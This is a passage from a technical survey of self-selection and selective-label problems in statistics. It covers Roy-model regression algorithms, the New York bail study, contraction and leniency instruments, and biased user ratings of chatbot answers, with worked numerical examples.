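As before, φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The first term is the same as in ordinary regression. The second is the log probability that the unseen outcome fell below y. For k outcomes and a general selection rule, the second term becomes the log probability that the k − 1 unseen outcomes took values at which the rule would still have chosen the recorded one. To compute it, the learner must integrate over all possible values of the unseen outcomes.

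A gradient step on this function moves the prediction for the recorded outcome towards its recorded value. It moves the prediction for an unseen outcome towards that outcome's average under the current model, given that it was lower than the recorded one. At x = 0 in the village, a hunter who earned 1 would have earned −0.29 on average by fishing, and a hunter who earned −1 would have earned −1.53. Over all hunters, fishing would have earned −0.56 on average. The fishers, who are the other half of the village, earned 0.56 on average. The average over both halves is 0, which is the true average for fishing, so at the true coefficients the steps cancel on average.

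With the maximum rule and independent noise, the likelihood splits into a separate problem for each model. Wherever a model lost, the winning outcome is an upper limit on that model's outcome. Other rules don't allow this split. In the known-index case, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' main contribution is a method that covers many of them.

Likelihoods with unseen outcomes often have several peaks, and a search can stop at the wrong one. The method avoids this if the selection rule is *convex-inducing*. This means that when any one outcome is fixed at any value a, the values of the other outcomes for which the rule would choose the fixed one form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. The maximum rule is convex-inducing because the other outcomes can take any values up to a. So is any rule that applies to each outcome its own increasing function and chooses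 the outcome with the largest result, such as comparing two test scores after adding a bonus to one.

Recording the middle of three outcomes fails the convexity condition. If the first outcome is 0, it is recorded when the other two are (−1, 3) or (3, −1). At the midpoint of those pairs, (1, 1), the first outcome is the smallest, so it is not recorded.

Convexity helps because restricting a normal variable to a convex set never increases its variance, while cutting out the middle can. A standard normal variable has a variance of 1. The variance falls to 0.36 if we keep only values below 0, and rises to 2.53 if we keep only values outside the range from −1 to 1.

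The curvature of the log-likelihood depends on this comparison, because each unseen outcome contributes its variance given that it lost, minus its unrestricted variance. Under a convex-inducing rule, this difference is never positive, so the unseen outcomes cannot bend the log-likelihood upwards and create a second peak. The recorded outcome always bends it downwards, as in ordinary regression. If each model produces the recorded outcome with a chance of at least α/k, the average downward curvature is at least α/(kσ²) in every direction, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Such a function is called strongly concave. It has a single peak, which gradient steps approach at a predictable rate.

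The remaining difficulty is computing the steps, since the average of the unseen outcomes given that they lost is an integral over k − 1 dimensions. The algorithm replaces that average with a single random draw:

1. Pick a record at random from a pool large enough that repeats are unlikely.
2. Draw a set of unseen outcomes from their distribution under the current coefficients, restricted to the values at which they lose.
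3. Move the recorded model's prediction towards the recorded value, and each other prediction towards its drawn value.
4. If the coefficients have grown beyond an assumed limit, bring them back to it. At the end, average the coefficients over all the steps.

The second step uses Langevin sampling, which starts from a point inside the right set. It repeatedly moves the point a little towards the unrestricted mean, adds a small random step, and returns the point to the nearest place in the set if it has left. After enough repetitions, the point is close to a random draw from the restricted distribution. The more obvious method, drawing from the unrestricted distribution until a draw lands in the set, could take exponentially long if the early guess at the coefficients is poor.

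Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 0.99, every estimated vector has a squared error of at most a constant times log(n)/n, where n is the number of records. The constant grows polynomially with k, with 1/α and with the sizes of the noise, features and coefficients. The running time is also polynomial. The features can follow any distribution that is bounded and varies in every direction. Econometricians had estimators for this problem as early as the 1970s, but for more than two outcomes they relied on simulation methods with no established convergence rate.

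The minimum chance α/k has to hold at every x in the data. In the worked case, y2 wins only about one time in 430 at x = 4, so a few very tall villagers are enough to make α tiny and the guarantee weak, even if the village has many hunters.

### Truncated regression

Now suppose that there is only one model, y = w·x + ε, and that a case disappears altogether when y falls outside some region. An example is a survey that leaves out every household above an income limit. This is truncated regression, which economists have studied since the 1950s. Heckman's two-step method does not work on truncated data, so the learner must know the region instead. Each surviving record then contributes

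log[φ((y − w·x)/σ)/σ] − log(chance of survival at x)

The second term corrects for the missing cases. The learner also needs the chance of survival to exceed some fixed amount at every x, for the same reason as with α.

These methods are sensitive to the learner's assumptions about the noise. Suppose that x has no effect, the true average is 0, the noise has a variance of 1, and only outcomes above 2 are recorded. The recorded outcomes then average 2.37, with a variance of 0.11. A learner who assumes the noise also has a variance of 0.11 will estimate the true average as about 2.2, because with so little noise an average of 0 would be very unlikely to produce these outcomes. *Efficient Truncated Linear Regression with Unknown Noise Variance* (Daskalakis, Stefanou and colleagues, 2021) uses an example of this kind to show why this approach fails. Trying many variances and keeping the one that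 best matches the variance of the residuals also fails.

Daskalakis and colleagues estimate the coefficients and the variance together by maximum likelihood, which becomes a convex problem when written in terms of w/σ² and 1/σ². They prove two error bounds. The first is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, but its constant grows exponentially as the chance of survival falls. The second has a constant that grows only polynomially, but the bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of records, so halving the error takes about sixteen times as much data.

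In truncated regression, the region where outcomes are recorded stays fixed while the learner adjusts the model. Under self-selection, the data missing from one model depend on the other models, so a wrong estimate of the hunting model can also make the learner misjudge which fishing incomes are missing. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give this as the reason self-selection is harder. The learner avoids this problem when the index is known, the maximum rule applies and the noise is independent, because the recorded outcome is then the upper limit on the missing ones. When the index is unknown, the learner can't tell which outcomes that limit applies to, so the problem remains.

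### Estimation with an unknown index

Fair and Jaffee's housing market is the standard example. Builders would supply w_S·x + ε_S houses and buyers would demand w_D·x + ε_D, but the sales figures record only the smaller of the two. Negating both quantities turns the minimum into a maximum, so results about the maximum apply here too.

The learner can no longer sort the records by model. In the worked case, an ordinary regression can use only the last column of the table, where the values rise by 0.51 between x = −2 and x = 0 and by 1.49 between x = 0 and x = 2. Further out, the curve is nearly flat on the left and has a slope of nearly 1 on the right, which suggests two models with slopes of about 0 and 1.

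Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that unlimited records determine all k models if the features are standard normal, the noise terms are independent and standard normal, and the recorded outcome is the largest. Nobody had shown this before, even for linear models. They prove it by identifying the models one at a time.

Among records in which x lies along a given direction, the most extreme outcomes come from the model whose vector extends furthest in that direction, and the average of a very high power of y shows how far it extends. Trying every direction gives the longest vector up to its sign, which a further test determines. Because the noise terms are independent, the chance that the largest outcome is below some value t is the product of the chances for the separate models. The learner can therefore remove the model it has found by dividing by that model's factor, which leaves the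 same problem with k − 1 models. In the worked case at x = 2, the chance that the recorded outcome is below 2 is 0.489, and the chance for the first model is 0.5. Dividing gives 0.977, the correct chance for the second model.

The learner recovers the vectors but cannot determine from the sales figures which is supply and which is demand. An economist has to identify them, for instance by using the fact that building costs should affect supply much more than demand.

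Algorithms that work with a finite number of records also need the models to be far enough apart. In the form that later papers use, the *separation condition* requires, for every pair of different models i and j,

|w_i·w_j| ≤ |w_i|² − Δ²

for some Δ above 0, and no vector may be longer than a bound B. In words, no other vector reaches as far in the direction of w_i as w_i itself does. If x lies far enough out in that direction, model i therefore wins. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) satisfy the condition. The vectors (1, 0) and (1.2, 0.5) violate it, because the second reaches further along the first axis than the first does. With a single feature no two models can satisfy it, since each vector would have to be longer than the other. The worked case is therefore outside the scope of these algorithms, although the identifiability theorem covers it.

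Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Zhou (2025), in *Can SGD Select Good Fishermen?*, write that nobody can identify the models without separation. This is too strong for independent normal noise, since the theorem does not require separation. The claim is true when all the models share the same noise. Suppose three models of one feature have slopes of 0, 0.5 and 1, and all three share the same noise in each case. The middle model never has the largest outcome at any x other than 0, so no amount of data would reveal it. With independent noise, it sometimes does have the largest outcome, and separation limits how rare this can be.

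### From exponential to polynomial time

The first algorithm, by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, starts by reducing the number of dimensions. It weights each record by the square of its outcome, if positive, and measures how much x varies in each direction. The weighted variance is larger in directions that affect at least one model's output than in directions that affect none, which leaves k dimensions to search. The algorithm then uses high powers of y to test a grid of candidate vectors, as in the identifiability proof. With ten steps per dimension and ten models, the grid has ten billion points. Each test uses only records in which x lies almost exactly along the candidate, and the share of such records falls exponentially with k, so the algorithm needs exponentially many records as well as exponential time. For two models, the same paper gives a different method that takes polynomial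 time.

*Sample-Efficient Linear Regression with Self-Selection Bias* (Gaitonde and Mossel, 2024) solved the data problem by using a much more common kind of record, in which x has a large component along the candidate vector v and its other components can be anything. If v is close to a true vector, that vector's model nearly always wins on these records, and the residual y − v·x averages about zero.

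Some false candidates also pass this test. In an example from the paper, k models each have a coefficient of 1 on one shared feature and a coefficient of 1 on a feature of their own. Let L be the square root of log k. When the shared feature equals 10L, the largest of the k sums of a private feature and its noise term adds about 2L, so the recorded outcome is about 12L. A false candidate with a coefficient of 1.2 on the shared feature alone also predicts 12L. Gaitonde and Mossel therefore test each candidate again with the shared feature at 40L, where the outcome is about 42L and the false candidate predicts 48L. A false candidate can pass both tests only if some true vector almost projects onto it, and in that case the mean square of the candidate's positive residuals is too large. These averages are easy to estimate, so a polynomial number of records is enough, but the algorithm still has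 to search the grid.

Kalavasis and colleagues use the grid only to find a rough starting point. They treat the problem as one of coarse data, in which the learner sees only a set that contains the true point. If there are two models and the recorded outcome is 1, one of the two outcomes is 1 and the other is at most 1. On a graph these possibilities form an L shape, which is not convex, so the argument that gave a single peak in the known-index case no longer holds. However, they prove that the likelihood is well behaved close to the true vectors, within a distance that shrinks polynomially with k and does not depend on the number of features. Once the search gets that close, gradient steps can refine the estimate, so greater accuracy no longer requires a finer grid.

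*Linear Regression with Self-Selection Bias in Polynomial Time*, by Felix Zhou, removes the search. It selects the records with very large outcomes and looks at their x, whereas the earlier methods choose a direction for x and look at the outcomes. An outcome is rarely that large unless x points along one of the k vectors, so the selected values of x cluster around those k directions.

To separate the clusters, the algorithm uses high-order moments, which are averages of products of many coordinates of x. For these records, a moment of order s is approximately a weighted sum with one term per model, where each term is s copies of that model's direction multiplied together. At high orders the terms hardly overlap, so standard matrix methods can separate them. For example, two directions 60 degrees apart overlap by 0.5 at order 1 but only 0.001 at order 10. The full set of moments would be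 too large to store, so the algorithm builds a compressed version one order at a time.

Once the algorithm has a direction, it runs an ordinary regression on the records in which x lies far in that direction, where one model nearly always produces the recorded outcome. The first round may miss models with short vectors, so the algorithm subtracts the contribution of the models it has found and repeats the process.

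In the table, ε is the permitted error, the times leave out polynomial factors, and O(k) means at most a constant multiple of k.

| Work | Method | Records needed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherapanamjeri and colleagues | Grid search with high powers of the outcome | Exponential in k | Exponential in k |
| Gaitonde and Mossel | Grid search with averages and mean squares | Polynomial | (log k / ε)^O(k) |
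| Kalavasis and colleagues | Rough grid search, then gradient steps | Polynomial | (k log k)^O(k) |
| Zhou | Moments of x among records with large outcomes | Polynomial | Polynomial |

Although its running time grows polynomially, Zhou's algorithm is impractical as the proof describes it. The exponent in the bound increases with B/Δ, and the constants are enormous. Even in the easiest case, an outcome counts as large in the proof only if it is hundreds of millions of standard deviations above average, and no real data set contains such a record. A practical version would need a far lower threshold, for which the proof gives no guarantee. Kalavasis and colleagues had asked whether a method based on gradient steps could solve the whole problem in polynomial time. Zhou's algorithm uses a different approach, so it does not answer that question.

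### How much depends on the assumptions

Linearity matters most when the index is unknown. A single curved model could reproduce the last column of the worked table exactly, and if its noise changed with x, it could also match the variance of the outcomes, which is 0.68 at x = 0 and 0.90 at x = 2. The learner finds two models only because the assumptions exclude one complicated model. When the index is known, the record at least shows that there are two trades. An analyst could replace w·x with a neural network and keep the same form of likelihood, but would lose the proof that the likelihood has a single peak.

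The known-index algorithm makes no assumption about the distribution of the features. All four unknown-index papers assume that the features are standard normal, and rely heavily on the fact that normal features occasionally take extreme values in every direction. A yes-or-no feature, such as whether a house has a garden, never takes such values. Even with normal features, only 0.13 per cent of records lie more than 3 standard deviations out in a given direction, and only about 3 in 10 million lie more than 5 out.

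The selection rule is hard to check from the data. Suppose that villagers enjoy hunting and will fish only if it pays at least 1 more. A learner who knows this can allow for it, since the rule is still convex-inducing after a constant is added to one outcome. In this example, 34 per cent of hunters would have earned more by fishing, but a learner who assumes that people take the better-paid trade will conclude that none would. That learner will underestimate average fishing income and overestimate average hunting income.

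People may also try to maximise and make mistakes, as a doctor does who cannot foresee exactly how each treatment would work. Consider two villages:

- In the first, fishing and hunting incomes have a correlation of 0.5, and everyone knows both incomes in advance and takes the larger.
- In the second, the two incomes are independent, but people choose on forecasts, each of which has an independent normal error as large as the variation in income itself.

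Both villages produce the same data. Half the people fish, fishers average 0.40, and the distribution of recorded incomes within each trade is the same in both villages. Yet nobody in the first village is in the wrong trade, while a quarter of the people in the second are. An analyst who assumes both independent incomes and perfect choice would expect selection to raise the fishers' average by 0.56. Subtracting that amount would make the analyst's estimate of average fishing income about a sixth of a standard deviation too low in either village.

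Heckman's two equations allow for mistakes of this kind because the unrecorded cause of selection need not be the difference between the two outcomes, but the method needs an instrument to be reliable. The algorithms in this section don't need one because they assume that the outcomes alone determine what is recorded.

### The dependence between unseen outcomes

The assumption about correlation has been criticized the longest. Statisticians met the problem in *competing risks*, where a medical record gives the time and cause of death. If a patient dies of heart disease, the record doesn't include when cancer would have killed them. David Cox pointed out around 1960 that nobody can tell from such data whether the two times are related, and Anastasios Tsiatis proved this in general in 1975. Honore and Heckman extended the result to Roy's model in their 1990 article.

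The argument is short. Let G(t) be the share of all recorded incomes that are at most t, and let g1(t) and g2(t) be the densities of recorded incomes from fishing and from hunting, so that g1 + g2 is the derivative of G. Now invent a village in which the two incomes are independent, with cumulative distributions

F_j(t) = exp( −∫ g_j(s)/G(s) ds ), integrating from t to infinity

Multiplying F1 by F2 gives G, so the larger of the two invented incomes has the right distribution. The density of people who fish and earn t is the derivative of F1, multiplied by F2. This equals (g1/G) × G, or g1, so the split between trades is also right. The invented village, where incomes are independent, therefore produces the same records as the real village, whatever the dependence between incomes there.

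The two villages can differ in the quantity the analyst wants to know, such as the share of all villagers who would earn less than 0 by fishing. Suppose the real incomes are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5, so that a third of the villagers have recorded incomes below 0. The share is then 50 per cent in the real village and 58 per cent, the square root of one third, in the invented one. If the analyst assumes only that people take the better-paid trade, the share could be anywhere between 33 and 67 per cent. Assuming that incomes are normal would give the real village's 50 per cent, but the answer would then depend on the shape of a distribution that nobody observes in full.

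Variation in the features can replace that assumption. Suppose that in some areas rabbits are scarcer, so that everyone's hunting income is lower by c, while fishing is unaffected. The share of people there with recorded incomes of at most t is the share with

fishing income ≤ t and original hunting income ≤ t + c

As t and c vary, this gives the entire joint distribution, including the dependence. The real and invented villages match perfectly where c = 0 but differ once c changes. Where hunting pays 1 less, 47 per cent of people in the real village have recorded incomes below 0, compared with 50 per cent in the invented one. Honore and Heckman used differences in prices between markets in the same way. The analyst therefore still needs an instrument, a feature that moves one outcome over a wide range without affecting the other.

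Estimating only the slopes requires weaker assumptions. Gaitonde and Mossel recover all the vectors w_j without knowing how the noise terms are correlated, or even that they are normal, as long as extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution. Their method works because it uses data far out in each direction, where one model produces the recorded outcome regardless of the noise. Zhou's algorithm is faster, but the learner has to supply the correlation, which must be the same for every pair of models. The slopes are enough to determine what makes a good fisher, but not how much the fishers would lose by hunting. At x = 0, that loss averages 1.13 if the two incomes are independent and 0.80 if their correlation is 0.5.

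## Labels that exist only after a decision or a voluntary response

In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced the term "selective labels" for outcomes, such as loan repayment, that exist only if a decision maker acted in a certain way. Similarly, a judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have returned to court if released on bail.

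D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem while consulting for a microlending company that wanted to try a model on decisions its loan officers had been making. When the model would have refused a loan that an officer granted, the repayment record showed which decision was right. There was no repayment record for loans that officers refused but the model would have granted. The company could therefore see how the model would save money by being stricter, but not whether it could safely lend to more people.

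### Training and testing on the released

Selective labels cause problems in both training and testing. A model trained on granted loans or released defendants learns from an unrepresentative sample. Testing on such cases can also make a bad model look good or a good one look bad, even if the developers trained it on other data.

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files. Half have family in the courtroom, and 10 per cent of these defendants would miss their court date if released. Of the other half, 40 per cent would, so the true rate for defendants with this file is 25 per cent. The judge can see whose family has come, releases all of those defendants and 20 per cent of the rest, and nobody records the reason. Of the 600 people released, 90 (15 per cent) miss their date.

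A model trained on these releases predicts 15 per cent for the file and appears perfectly accurate when tested on released defendants. A second model that predicts the true 25 per cent appears to overestimate the rate. Its mean squared error on the released defendants is 0.1375, compared with 0.1275 for the first model. Over all 1,000 defendants, however, the second model has the lower error, 0.1875 compared with 0.1975. Importance weighting does not change the test result, because all 600 released defendants have the same recorded features and therefore the same weight. It would work if the judge had no information beyond the file.

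Even then, some kinds of case may never get a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), by De-Arteaga and colleagues, argues that the cases experts find easiest to reject never appear in the labelled data. If every officer refuses applicants with a recent bankruptcy, a model can only predict their outcomes by extrapolating from other applicants. The paper proposes filling in a bad outcome for cases that several decision makers would consistently refuse. These labels add real knowledge if the experts are right, but they also add any prejudice the experts share to the training data.

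Retraining may not help when the model makes the decisions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* gives the example of a lender that scores applicants by θx, accepts those who score at least 0, and caps θ at B. If θ is positive, the lender accepts only applicants with x = 1, all of whom turn out to have y = 1. The training loss on those applicants keeps falling as θ grows, so retraining sets θ to B. The new model accepts the same people, so later rounds provide no evidence about the others.

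### Contraction

Judges who hear similar cases often release very different shares of defendants. Lakkaraju and colleagues used that difference in a method they called contraction, which compares a model with human decision makers without guessing at missing outcomes. They tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

Suppose that a court assigns cases to judges as if at random, and that a lenient and a strict judge have each heard 1,000. The analyst then proceeds as follows:

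1. Take the cases of the most lenient judge, who released 900 defendants, of whom 150 missed court.
2. Rank those 900 by the model's predicted risk. All of them have known outcomes.
3. Detain the riskiest on paper until the release rate matches the strict judge's. That judge released 700, so the analyst removes 200 people, of whom 70 had missed court.
4. Compare failures per case heard. The remaining 700 include 80 failures, or 8.0 per cent of the 1,000 cases. The strict judge's releases included 105, or 10.5 per cent.

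The model seems to have done better than the strict judge. But if cases were not assigned at random, the lenient judge may have had easier ones. The comparison also assumes that the two judges are about equally good at using information that is not in the file. The model started from 900 people whom the lenient judge had already screened, so if that judge is unusually good at spotting people who will abscond, the 8.0 per cent is due to both the judge's screening and the model's.

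A court that relied on the model alone would have no such screening. Suppose the 700 people whom the model rates safest include 30 whom the lenient judge detained. The other 670 have known outcomes, with 75 failures, so the total number of failures is between 75 and 105. At 105, the model does no better than the strict judge. The range is narrower when the model would also detain more of the people the lenient judge detained. Contraction also cannot evaluate a release rate above the lenient judge's 90 per cent, and its estimates are noisy if that judge heard few cases.

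### The New York bail study

The best-known application is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. It covered more than 750,000 people arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74 per cent of them, and about 15 per cent of those released missed a court date. State law required judges to consider only that risk, so the researchers used missed court dates as their main outcome. They trained an algorithm built from many small decision trees on each defendant's age, current charge and prior record, and tested it on held-out cases.

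They estimated that, at the judges' own release rate, the algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent, or that it could cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 per cent with no change in missed dates. Contraction alone cannot produce these figures, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judges jailed. The researchers filled in those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar files, a step that can give wrong estimates if the judges acted on information missing from the files. In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2023) describe the contraction result more modestly, as showing that algorithms can outperform some judges.

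The judges released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed court. This finding is harder to dismiss, because judges with useful private information would have released the safest members of that group. The defendants they jailed would presumably have missed court even more often.

Judges may care about more than missed court dates. For example, a judge may release a risky defendant out of concern for the defendant's children. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledged this and repeated the analysis for other outcomes, including violent crime. They again found gains, which the algorithm could achieve while reducing racial disparities. They could not repeat the analysis for concerns that the data did not record.

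The study also simulated replacing the judge with the algorithm, whereas in a real court the judge sees a score and can ignore it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Ben-Michael and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in which judges received a risk score's recommendation in some cases and not in others. The recommendations did not make the judges' decisions on cash bail more accurate, and the score alone would have done worse than the judges did.

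### What a trial can settle

A randomized trial can compare judges with and without a score even though outcomes are missing for the people they detain. Suppose each arm of the trial has 1,000 cases. Judges without the score release 800 people, of whom 640 return to court and 160 do not. Judges with it release 700, of whom 600 return and 100 do not. Nobody knows how many people in each thousand would have returned if released, but random assignment makes that number, N, about the same in both arms. Judges without the score needlessly detained N − 640 people, and judges with it N − 600. The score therefore prevents 60 missed court dates but adds about 40 needless detentions, whatever N is.

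D'Amour shows that the result combines the same two quantities as contraction, the release rate and the failure rate. Expressing the result in terms of errors makes the errors easier to weigh, because they harm different people, such as the lender when a borrower defaults or the applicant who is wrongly refused. The argument assumes that a person released with the score's help behaves as they would if a judge had released them unaided.

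A model acting alone makes no real decisions in such a trial, so the trial can only give a range for its accuracy. The range is narrower if the analyst combines both arms. Consider 1,000 loan applicants in each arm whom the model would accept:

| Officers' policy | Loans | Repaid | Defaulted | Possible defaults if the model lent to all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 800 | 600 | 200 | 200 to 400 |
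| Cautious | 700 | 660 | 40 | 40 to 340 |
| Both together | | At least 660 | At least 200 | 200 to 340 |

The permissive policy shows that at least 200 of these people would default, and the cautious one shows that at least 660 would repay. Contraction, which uses only the most lenient decision maker, would leave a range of 200 instead of 140. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that nobody can narrow the range further without more assumptions about how the officers decide.

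### Leniency as an instrument

A court or bank that assigns cases by rota unintentionally runs a similar trial. Chen and colleagues treat the assigned decision maker as an instrument. This requires decision makers to differ in how often they approve similar cases, to be assigned at random given the recorded features, and to affect the recorded label only through the decision to approve. Chen and colleagues say the last condition holds automatically because each case in their set-up has a single true label. In practice, a judge who orders weekly phone calls for everyone released may change whether people return to court, which would violate the condition.

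With the outcome Y equal to 1 for a failure, D equal to 1 for a release and Z a number that stands for the judge, they ask when the failure rate at x equals

Cov(DY, Z | x) / Cov(D, Z | x)

For two judges, this is the gap in recorded failures per case divided by the gap in release rates. The defendants with identical files have a true failure rate of 25 per cent. The judge who releases everyone with family present and 20 per cent of the rest releases 60 per cent overall and records 9 failures per 100 cases. A more lenient judge, who releases everyone with family present and 60 per cent of the rest, releases 80 per cent overall and records 17 failures per 100 cases. The ratio is 8/20, or 40 per cent, which is the failure rate of defendants without family in court, the only group on which the two judges disagree.

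Now suppose the strict judge releases 80 per cent of those with family present and 40 per cent of the others. The lenient judge's release rate is then 20 percentage points higher for both groups, and the formula gives 5/20, the correct 25 per cent. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula works whenever private information shifts every judge's chance of releasing someone by the same amount, no matter how differently the judges read the file. This condition is close to contraction's premise of comparable skill, and Chen and colleagues consider such conditions too strong for many applications. In the example where the formula failed, the lenient judge's record alone puts the true rate between 17 and 37 per cent, which rules out the formula's answer, but it will not always be possible to detect the mistake from the data.

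Without such a condition, the instrument gives only bounds, which the analyst calculates as in the loan table. Chen and colleagues train a classifier on these bounds by limiting its worst-case excess error. If a defendant's chance of failure lies between 30 and 90 per cent, predicting failure gives an error rate at most 40 percentage points above that of the best possible prediction, while predicting success gives one up to 80 points above it. The classifier therefore predicts failure, and the case gets a weight of 0.4, the difference between 0.8 and 0.4.

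One experiment used 10,459 approved home loans with known repayment and hid some of the labels. Ten simulated loan officers made the decisions, partly on information that the learner could not see. Weighting on the recorded features did about as well as no correction. The method based on bounds gained more as the officers relied more on hidden information. It also beat the exact formula in simulations where the exact formula was valid, probably because dividing by a small estimated gap in approval rates is unstable. However, the officers were simulated, and because the data held only loans that a real lender had approved, the experiment provides no evidence about people whom real lenders turn down.

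### Proving that a better rule exists

Regulators sometimes need to know only whether a better algorithm exists. US employment law, for example, can forbid a selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less harm to that group. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) work out when an analyst can prove that a better algorithm exists without assuming anything about why labels are missing. They define a better algorithm as one that makes fewer errors in each of two groups without widening the gap between their approval rates.

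The test assumes, in the current algorithm's favor, that it is right about every case with a missing outcome. Suppose it refuses 100 applicants of some type, but loan officers lent to 70 of them anyway and 60 repaid. Even if the other 30 would all have defaulted, refusing would be right 40 times and wrong 60 times, so lending to this type would be more accurate. If the officers had lent to only 40 and 36 had repaid, refusing might be right 64 times, and the analyst could not show that lending is more accurate.

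An alternative that passes this test in both groups is better under every possible set of missing outcomes. Liu and colleagues also show how to construct the alternative with the largest guaranteed gain. But the test needs recorded outcomes of both sorts for every kind of case, so it cannot handle applicants whom every officer refuses. The paper's confidence sets and significance tests rest on a much stronger assumption, selection on observables. Liu and colleagues have not yet applied their methods to real data.

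### Expert guesses at the missing outcome

A medical decision can make it impossible to learn what would have happened without it. Many patients remain in a coma after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery and the patient dies, no one can know whether the patient would have woken up. A model that counts such deaths as failures to recover mostly learns to predict when doctors withdraw life support.

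Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used expert opinion instead in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. Of 2,497 patients at a single centre, 1,068 had a usable outcome, of whom 68 per cent recovered. For the other 1,429, doctors had limited treatment, or another condition such as organ failure had cut recovery short. Three to five experts had read a summary of each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. The researchers then trained neural networks to fit the known outcomes and, to varying degrees, the experts' estimates. For the networks in the last two rows, they also gave extra weight to patients known not to have recovered.

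| Training | Ranking of known patients (AUROC) | Squared error on known patients | Average distance from experts on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate use of expert estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong use of expert estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The three networks have practically the same AUROC, which is the chance that a patient who recovered gets a higher prediction than one who did not. Medical papers often emphasise this measure. But for the uncertain patients, the first network's predictions differ from the experts' estimates by 41 percentage points on average, and the last network's by 5.

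The closer match comes with much less accurate predictions for known patients. Predicting 68 per cent for every known patient would give a squared error of 0.218, which is lower than the error of either network that used expert estimates. The strongly aligned network also lowered its predictions for uncertain patients almost uniformly, including those to whom every expert had given more than a 1 per cent chance.

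Agreement with experts does not establish accuracy, either. Shen and colleagues treat the experts' estimates as beliefs, not as true outcomes, and no later observation can show whether the estimates were right. The experts gained their experience in a system where doctors often withdraw treatment from such patients, so they may share the pessimism that led to those withdrawals and left the outcomes unobserved.

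### Random approvals

Unlike those doctors, a lender can grant some of the loans it would normally refuse. Suppose it refuses 2,000 applicants a year and picks 100 of them at random to receive a loan. It loses 5,000 on each default and earns 500 on each repaid loan. If 30 of the 100 default, the experiment costs 115,000, and the lender can estimate the default rate among refused applicants with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Halving that error would take 400 loans and cost about 460,000. The lender set the 5 per cent chance of selection itself, so its weights for these borrowers are exact. The loan officers' private impressions don't bias the estimate, because they don't affect which of the refused applicants are picked.

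Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, studies how to balance the losses from accepting risky people against the value of their labels over a sequence of decisions. Models are usually updated only on the people they accept, which can leave a lender stuck with a poor policy. For example, if 30 per cent of borrowers of some type default, the lender can still profit from that type at its usual interest rate, but there is a 9 per cent chance that the first two borrowers both default. A lender that then refuses the whole type gets no more labels and never discovers its mistake. A lender that is too optimistic soon discovers its mistake because it keeps lending and seeing the outcomes. Under Wei's policy, the lender therefore starts by accepting people on whom it expects to lose a little money, because their labels improve later decisions. The acceptance threshold rises as labels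 accumulate and each new one matters less.

Courts and hospitals have much less room to randomise decisions for the sake of collecting labels. A judge can hardly release people who seem dangerous just to obtain their missing labels. Randomising only among borderline cases limits the harm, but the resulting labels provide little information about the people furthest from the threshold.

### Ratings that users volunteer

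People who use a chatbot or a film site choose whether to leave a rating. A lender refuses an application before there is any outcome to record, but a chatbot user decides whether to rate an answer after seeing it, so the selection can depend directly on the answer's quality.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 800 of which satisfy the user. One per cent of satisfied users and 10 per cent of dissatisfied users leave a rating, so the operator receives 8 positive ratings and 20 negative ones, and 29 per cent are positive. The operator would expect the same counts from a second chatbot that satisfied users with only about 286 of its 1,000 answers, if 2.8 per cent of both groups left a rating. The operator cannot distinguish the two chatbots using the ratings alone, and collecting more of them would not help.

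What the operator lacks is one number, the ratio κ between the response rates of dissatisfied and satisfied users. If q is the share of answers that satisfy, then

q / (1 − q) = κ × (positive ratings / negative ratings)

With 8 positive and 20 negative ratings, q is 29 per cent if κ is 1, 44 per cent if κ is 2, 67 per cent if κ is 5, and 80 per cent if κ is 10.

Recommender systems researchers met this problem earlier, since people mostly rate films they chose to watch. A common remedy is importance weighting, which weights each rating by the inverse of its *propensity*, the estimated chance that the user rates that film. This works if the choice to rate depends only on the user's recorded history, which might show a taste for horror, for example. If people with the same history decide whether to rate a film based on how much they liked it, researchers also need a sample of ratings for items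 that users did not choose. Yahoo collected one by asking users of its music service to rate randomly selected songs.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) examine the problem for language models in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. They started with 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public data set in which GPT-4 has scored every answer from 1 to 10. They counted scores of 7 or more as satisfactory, so the true share of satisfactory answers was 62.5 per cent. They then grouped the prompts by topic, dropped the half that fitted no group, hid the scores and simulated users' ratings. In each topic, between 2 and 12 per cent of satisfied users responded, and dissatisfied users responded up to ten times as often.

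| Method | Estimated quality | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ratings | 26.2% | 36.3 |
| Weighting by topic | 37.9% | 24.6 |
| Response rates estimated from the ratings, the same for all topics | 84.7% | 22.2 |
| Response rates estimated from the ratings, separate for each topic | 30.0% | 32.5 |
| Separate response rates, with outside knowledge of them | 54.8% | 7.7 |

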